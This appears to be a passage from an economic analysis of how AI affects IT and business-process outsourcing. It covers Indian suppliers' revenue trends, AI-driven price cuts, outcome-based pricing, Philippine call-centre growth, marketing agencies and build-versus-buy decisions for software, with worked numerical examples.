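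Over a full year, most of these suppliers are growing slowly. TCS had 3.2% more revenue in the June quarter than a year earlier at constant exchange rates. Cognizant (2026), an American competitor, had 4.1% more, and the value of the contracts it signed over twelve months rose 5% to $29.1 billion. Infosys has cut its growth forecast for the financial year ending in March 2027 from between 1.5% and 3% to between 1% and 2%.

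Staff numbers do not suggest a collapse either. TCS cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025, but IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026) reports that it had 598,056 staff at the end of September, up from 593,798 in June. V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys, told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that suppliers no longer need many beginners, because AI agents can do basic coding. Yet beginners made up 6,136 of the 6,450 people HCLTech added.

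The totals combine two opposite trends. TCS reports its AI revenue at a yearly rate, which was $2.6 billion in the June quarter and $3.1 billion in the September quarter. Dividing by four and subtracting the result from total revenue gives the change in everything else:

| TCS revenue | June quarter | September quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI work | $650 million | $775 million | +19% |
| All other work | $6,974 million | about $6,890 million | about −1.2% |
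| Total | $7,624 million | about $7,660 million | +0.5% |

At Infosys, AI work grew by 29% in the quarter and reached 10.5% of revenue. The same calculation implies that its other revenue fell by about 1.3%. At that rate, it would fall by about 5% in a year.

Some of this may be relabelling, because a company can start counting an old project as AI work once its engineers use AI. Suppliers' definitions of AI work also vary widely. TCS counts just over 10% of its revenue as AI work. Hexaware, a smaller Indian supplier, calls more than half of its revenue "AI infused", meaning AI produced at least part of the work, according to Business Standard's *AI can lower price of IT projects by up to 25%* (2026).

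### Lower prices or less work?

IT work has no natural unit, so a fall in price is easy to mistake for a fall in quantity. Dhruvaraj describes a job that used to take five engineers and now takes three. The client buys 40% fewer hours at the same hourly rate, but gets the same finished work for 40% less. Finished work is the right measure for the make-or-buy decision because the supplier still does the whole job.

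Analysts at Nomura, a Japanese bank, estimate that price cuts due to AI will reduce Indian IT companies' revenue by 3% to 4% in the current financial year, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Spread evenly, that is a little under 1% a quarter, which would account for most of the fall in non-AI revenue at TCS and Infosys, so lost work could explain only a small part of it.

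The estimate also implies that clients are buying more work. If Infosys grows by 1% to 2% despite losing 3% to 4% from lower prices, its volume of work must be growing by about 4% to 6%. This is rough, because Nomura's figure covers the whole industry and Infosys may have lost more or less than average. Some of the extra work is new AI projects, which clients might not have bought from anyone before.

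Analysts disagree about the outlook. Nomura expects the pressure on revenue to start easing within two to three quarters. The Indian broker Systematix, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026), expects rapid advances in AI to put more pressure on prices for traditional work in the near to medium term. Both firms sell research to investors, and neither can see the prices in individual contracts.

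### Who does the work now?

In a Bloomberg interview published by Business Standard in August 2026, Hexaware's chief executive, Srikrishna Ramakarthikeyan, said customers could demand fees 20% to 25% lower for some of the company's work. A Chinese summary of his remarks, CFi.CN's *AI将IT服务价格压低25% 外包巨头加速业务转型* (2026), adds that Hexaware had not yet lost a contract because a client used AI itself. Clients can also use AI to shrink their own IT teams, so in-house teams and suppliers may be losing staff at the same time.

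This and the executives' claim that they were losing work to clients can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose a client pays a supplier $1 million a year to look after ten applications. It takes one back and gets a 25% discount on the other nine, so it now pays $675,000. The supplier keeps the contract but loses $325,000 a year, of which $100,000 is work that moved in-house and $225,000 is a price cut.

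Ramakarthikeyan also had a reason to reassure investors, because Hexaware's shares had fallen by more than a fifth since early 2025. Executives who admit to losing work are more believable because they are speaking against their own interest, although AI is also a convenient excuse for weak sales.

A client can also use AI to get more from a supplier without paying less. Dhruvaraj reports that some clients who reopen contracts early ask for extra work at the same cost or for a share of the savings. If a supplier does 20% more work for the same fee, the price of each piece of work falls by about 17%, but recorded spending does not change. According to an analyst at the research firm Gartner, early renegotiation is not yet widespread and happens mostly at large companies that can measure what AI saves. Most clients are still working out their gains, so more price cuts may follow.

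Some of the work that leaves the largest suppliers goes to smaller ones, so it is still outsourced. Revenue at Persistent Systems grew by 16% in the June quarter and at Coforge by a third, compared with 1% to 3% at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. Ishwarbharath B and colleagues explain that a huge workforce helps less in winning contracts now that AI does more of the work. Smaller suppliers have also offered more flexible prices. Revenue at the French supplier Capgemini grew by 11.7% in the September quarter at constant exchange rates (Dhruvaraj 2026, *Capgemini Q3 revenue rises 11.7% as AI demand drives second upgrade*). Any of these growth figures can include sales from acquired businesses, so they may overstate how much work the companies won.

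AI vendors are also entering the market. webindia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (2026) summarises a Systematix report on Ode with Anthropic, a company backed by investors including Blackstone. Ode builds and supports systems based on Anthropic's Claude models for mid-sized businesses and companies owned by private equity funds. Systematix expects large multinationals to keep using established IT suppliers, some of which, including Infosys, are also Anthropic's partners. Even when an established supplier keeps the contract, some of the money can go to an AI vendor. Hexaware expects AI tokens to become a new item in its clients' technology budgets.

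Work has also moved from a company's own staff to a supplier. In October 2026, TCS announced that it would take over the American retailer Best Buy's "global capability center" in India, an office that a company sets up abroad to do its own IT and office work. Best Buy had already offshored this work and will now outsource it too. TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, called its deals with Best Buy and Porsche a new kind of partnership for using AI on a large scale. A single case cannot show a trend, but AI can be a reason to outsource work.

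### Paying for results instead of hours

IT suppliers have traditionally charged for the hours their staff work. A supplier paid this way loses 40% of its revenue from a job if it uses AI to do the work with three engineers instead of five, so it has little reason to make that change quickly. Clients have reason to question the hours they are billed for, especially when suppliers advertise their use of AI. For example, Cognizant's chief executive said that AI now assists more than half of the company's software development, according to *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026).

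Suppliers are therefore moving towards fixed prices for whole jobs and towards outcome pricing, where the client pays for a result such as a solved problem or a measured saving. *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI* (Malik 2026) describes this as a growing trend. Krithivasan told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that TCS uses measures of results in about 80% of its contracts for clients' finance, human resources and other business services. A person with knowledge of the matter said this share had doubled since late 2023. HCLTech went further in a contract with the German utility E.ON. Two people familiar with the contract said E.ON pays nothing for the first year, and later payments depend on efficiency gains and business results.

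Pricing by outcome changes the make-or-buy decision because it moves risk from the client to the supplier. Suppose a company wants to automate its invoices. Doing the project in-house would cost $600,000, and would save $1 million if it works, which the company thinks is 70% likely. A supplier offers to do it for 65% of the savings and to charge nothing if it fails.

| | If it works (70%) | If it fails (30%) | On average |
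|---|---|---|---|
| Company does the project | gains $400,000 | loses $600,000 | gains $100,000 |
| Supplier does it for 65% of savings | gains $350,000 | $0 | gains $245,000 |

The company should accept the offer unless it is more than 92% sure that its own project would work. The supplier can afford to make the offer if it can reuse a system it built for other clients. The supplier earns $55,000 on average if the project costs it $400,000.

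AI can remove this advantage. If AI tools cut the company's own cost to $400,000 as well, doing the project itself brings in $300,000 on average, and it should do so if it is more than 62% sure of success. A cautious company might still pay the supplier to carry the risk.

Outcome prices are also harder for clients to judge. A client that pays by the hour can see from its bills when a job starts to take less time. If it pays per result, the supplier's costs can halve without the client noticing, so the client may not realise that it could now do the work more cheaply itself. Suppliers like this pricing. Hexaware, which has moved to fixed prices, says that hourly billing does not reflect gains in productivity.

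Which result the client pays for also matters. Suppose a supplier charges $8 for every support request it closes, and the client could solve requests itself for $9 each. If 15% of closed requests are not solved, those customers come back and the supplier charges again. The client then pays $8/0.85, or about $9.41, for each solved request, and would save money by doing the work itself. Pricing by outcome therefore suits work whose results the client can check easily. When results are hard to check, the client spends less on counting hours but more on checking results.

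### Why call centres in the Philippines are still growing

In July 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI would make some kinds of job disappear completely, and gave customer support as the clearest example. In May 2026 he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how fast AI would displace jobs. Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) cites these remarks alongside figures from the Philippines, the largest centre for outsourced phone support. The figures come from the industry's trade association, IBPAP, and the last column is revenue divided by the number of workers.

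| | Export revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $40 billion | about 1.9 million | about $21,100 |
| 2026 (forecast) | $42.3 billion | 1.96 million | about $21,600 |
| 2028 (target set in 2022) | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |
| 2028 (new low estimate) | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | about $23,400 |
| 2028 (new high estimate) | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | about $23,600 |

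IBPAP expects revenue to grow by about 6% in 2026 and the workforce by about 3%. The price and quantity of the industry's work don't seem to be falling overall, though suppliers may be charging less for simple calls and making up for it with harder ones.

IBPAP's new estimates for 2028 are 14% to 27% below its old target. It cut revenue and jobs by about the same proportion, so it seems to expect less work than planned, not lower revenue per worker. In the low case, the industry would employ 110,000 fewer people in 2028 than in 2026. IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, blamed AI, changes in what buyers want and stronger competition from other countries. A trade association has an interest in making its industry look healthy to foreign clients, so the lower estimates deserve more weight than its forecast of growth for 2026.

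One reason for the growth is that offshore workers are cheap. Suppose an AI system costs $1 for each customer it deals with, and passes the customers it cannot help to a person. It saves money only if it solves a large enough share of problems by itself:

- If a person costs $2.50 per case, AI has to solve more than 40% of cases.
- If a person costs $10 per case, as in a richer country, AI has to solve more than 10%.

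With these invented costs, a company should use AI to replace expensive agents at home well before it replaces cheap ones in Manila. Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per problem solved, which is more than many offshore agents now cost per problem. That prediction is uncertain because computing gets cheaper every year, though harder problems can use more of it. In Ide and Talamàs's model, advanced AI can also raise demand for low-cost workers abroad.

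Growth may also reflect decisions that companies made before AI could handle many calls. In a Gartner survey of 321 heads of customer service, 91% said their executives were pressing them to introduce AI in 2026. The research firm Cavell still expects the number of human contact-centre agents worldwide to grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, and estimates that there would be about 1.9 million more without automation.

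Cavell's total does not separate companies' own agents from suppliers', and the Philippine figures may include centres that foreign companies own, which is offshoring without outsourcing. Together, the figures suggest that suppliers have kept most of the work so far and that AI is mainly slowing job growth.

### Marketing departments and their agencies

A small amount of evidence suggests that firms are outsourcing less marketing. *In-House vs. Outsourcing*, by the business research organisation The Conference Board, summarises a February 2026 discussion among marketing and communications leaders at the organisation's member companies. About half said their outsourcing had not changed over the previous 18 months, and the rest reported a modest fall. The Conference Board thinks the fall is probably because companies can do more themselves with AI.

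Lower prices could explain some of the fall. One participant's company had asked its suppliers for savings because they were using AI, and the organisation says that AI has strengthened marketing teams' position in negotiations. A manager whose agency now charges 10% less may well say that the company outsources less, even if the agency does the same work. Another company had reduced the number of agencies it used, which moves work between suppliers without bringing it in-house.

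One company had clearly moved work to its own staff. It had built an in-house agency over the years and now outsources only strategic, big-budget projects that need outside expertise. This fits the volume threshold, since a company produces routine advertising all year but runs a big campaign only occasionally. But the move took years, so AI cannot be the only cause. Participants also kept work in-house to protect confidential data and to avoid disruption when an agency changes its team. They hired agencies for skills they lacked and for a wider view of customers and culture.

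The Conference Board has less at stake than an agency or an AI vendor would, but this was a discussion, not a representative survey. People who choose to attend a meeting about bringing work in-house may be more likely than others to have done it. The participants expect AI to handle up to half of current marketing tasks within three to five years. Even if they are right, AI could take those tasks from their own staff as easily as from their agencies. Freelance writers, whose job posts on Upwork have fallen sharply, seem to have lost more work than agencies, which usually sell a whole campaign.

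### Do firms now write the software they used to buy?

Companies also rent finished software, and AI coding tools let some of them write their own. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* predicts that they will do this mainly for simple applications. Many investors seem to expect such a shift too. Ishwarbharath B and colleagues report that software companies around the world have suffered from worries that AI will make key parts of their business obsolete. But share prices reflect what investors expect, so they can fall before any customers cancel.

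Per-user prices give larger companies more reason to build their own software. Suppose a company with 400 employees pays $25 a month per employee for an application that handles holiday requests, or $120,000 a year. With AI, it could spend $90,000 to write a replacement that lasts three years, and $75,000 a year on part of an engineer's time to maintain it. That comes to $105,000 a year, so the company should build. At $300 a year per employee for the subscription, building is cheaper for companies with more than 350 employees. If the vendor cuts its price by 15%, that threshold rises to about 412, and the company should keep its subscription.

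A software vendor's sales could therefore fall because its customers built their own software, negotiated a discount, needed fewer subscriptions for a smaller workforce, or hired an IT supplier to write a replacement. Hexaware plans to sell products that free its clients from paying licence fees, according to CFi.CN. If the plan works, those clients will still be outsourcing, but to a different supplier.

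Two findings from earlier sections fit the idea that firms build more software themselves. Web development has lost more of its share of job posts on Upwork than any other category, and start-ups built around AI employ a larger share of engineers than other start-ups. Neither shows that a firm stopped paying for a product and wrote its own. To count such cases, researchers would have to match cancelled subscriptions with the software that replaced them and find out who employs the people who maintain it.

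The evidence is clearer for software that companies order from IT suppliers. According to Dhruvaraj, the pressure to reopen contracts is most visible in software development, testing and maintenance, where AI tools most directly reduce the effort. Clients for these services are asking for lower prices or more work for the same money, and some are checking whether their own AI tools reduce what they need from the supplier.
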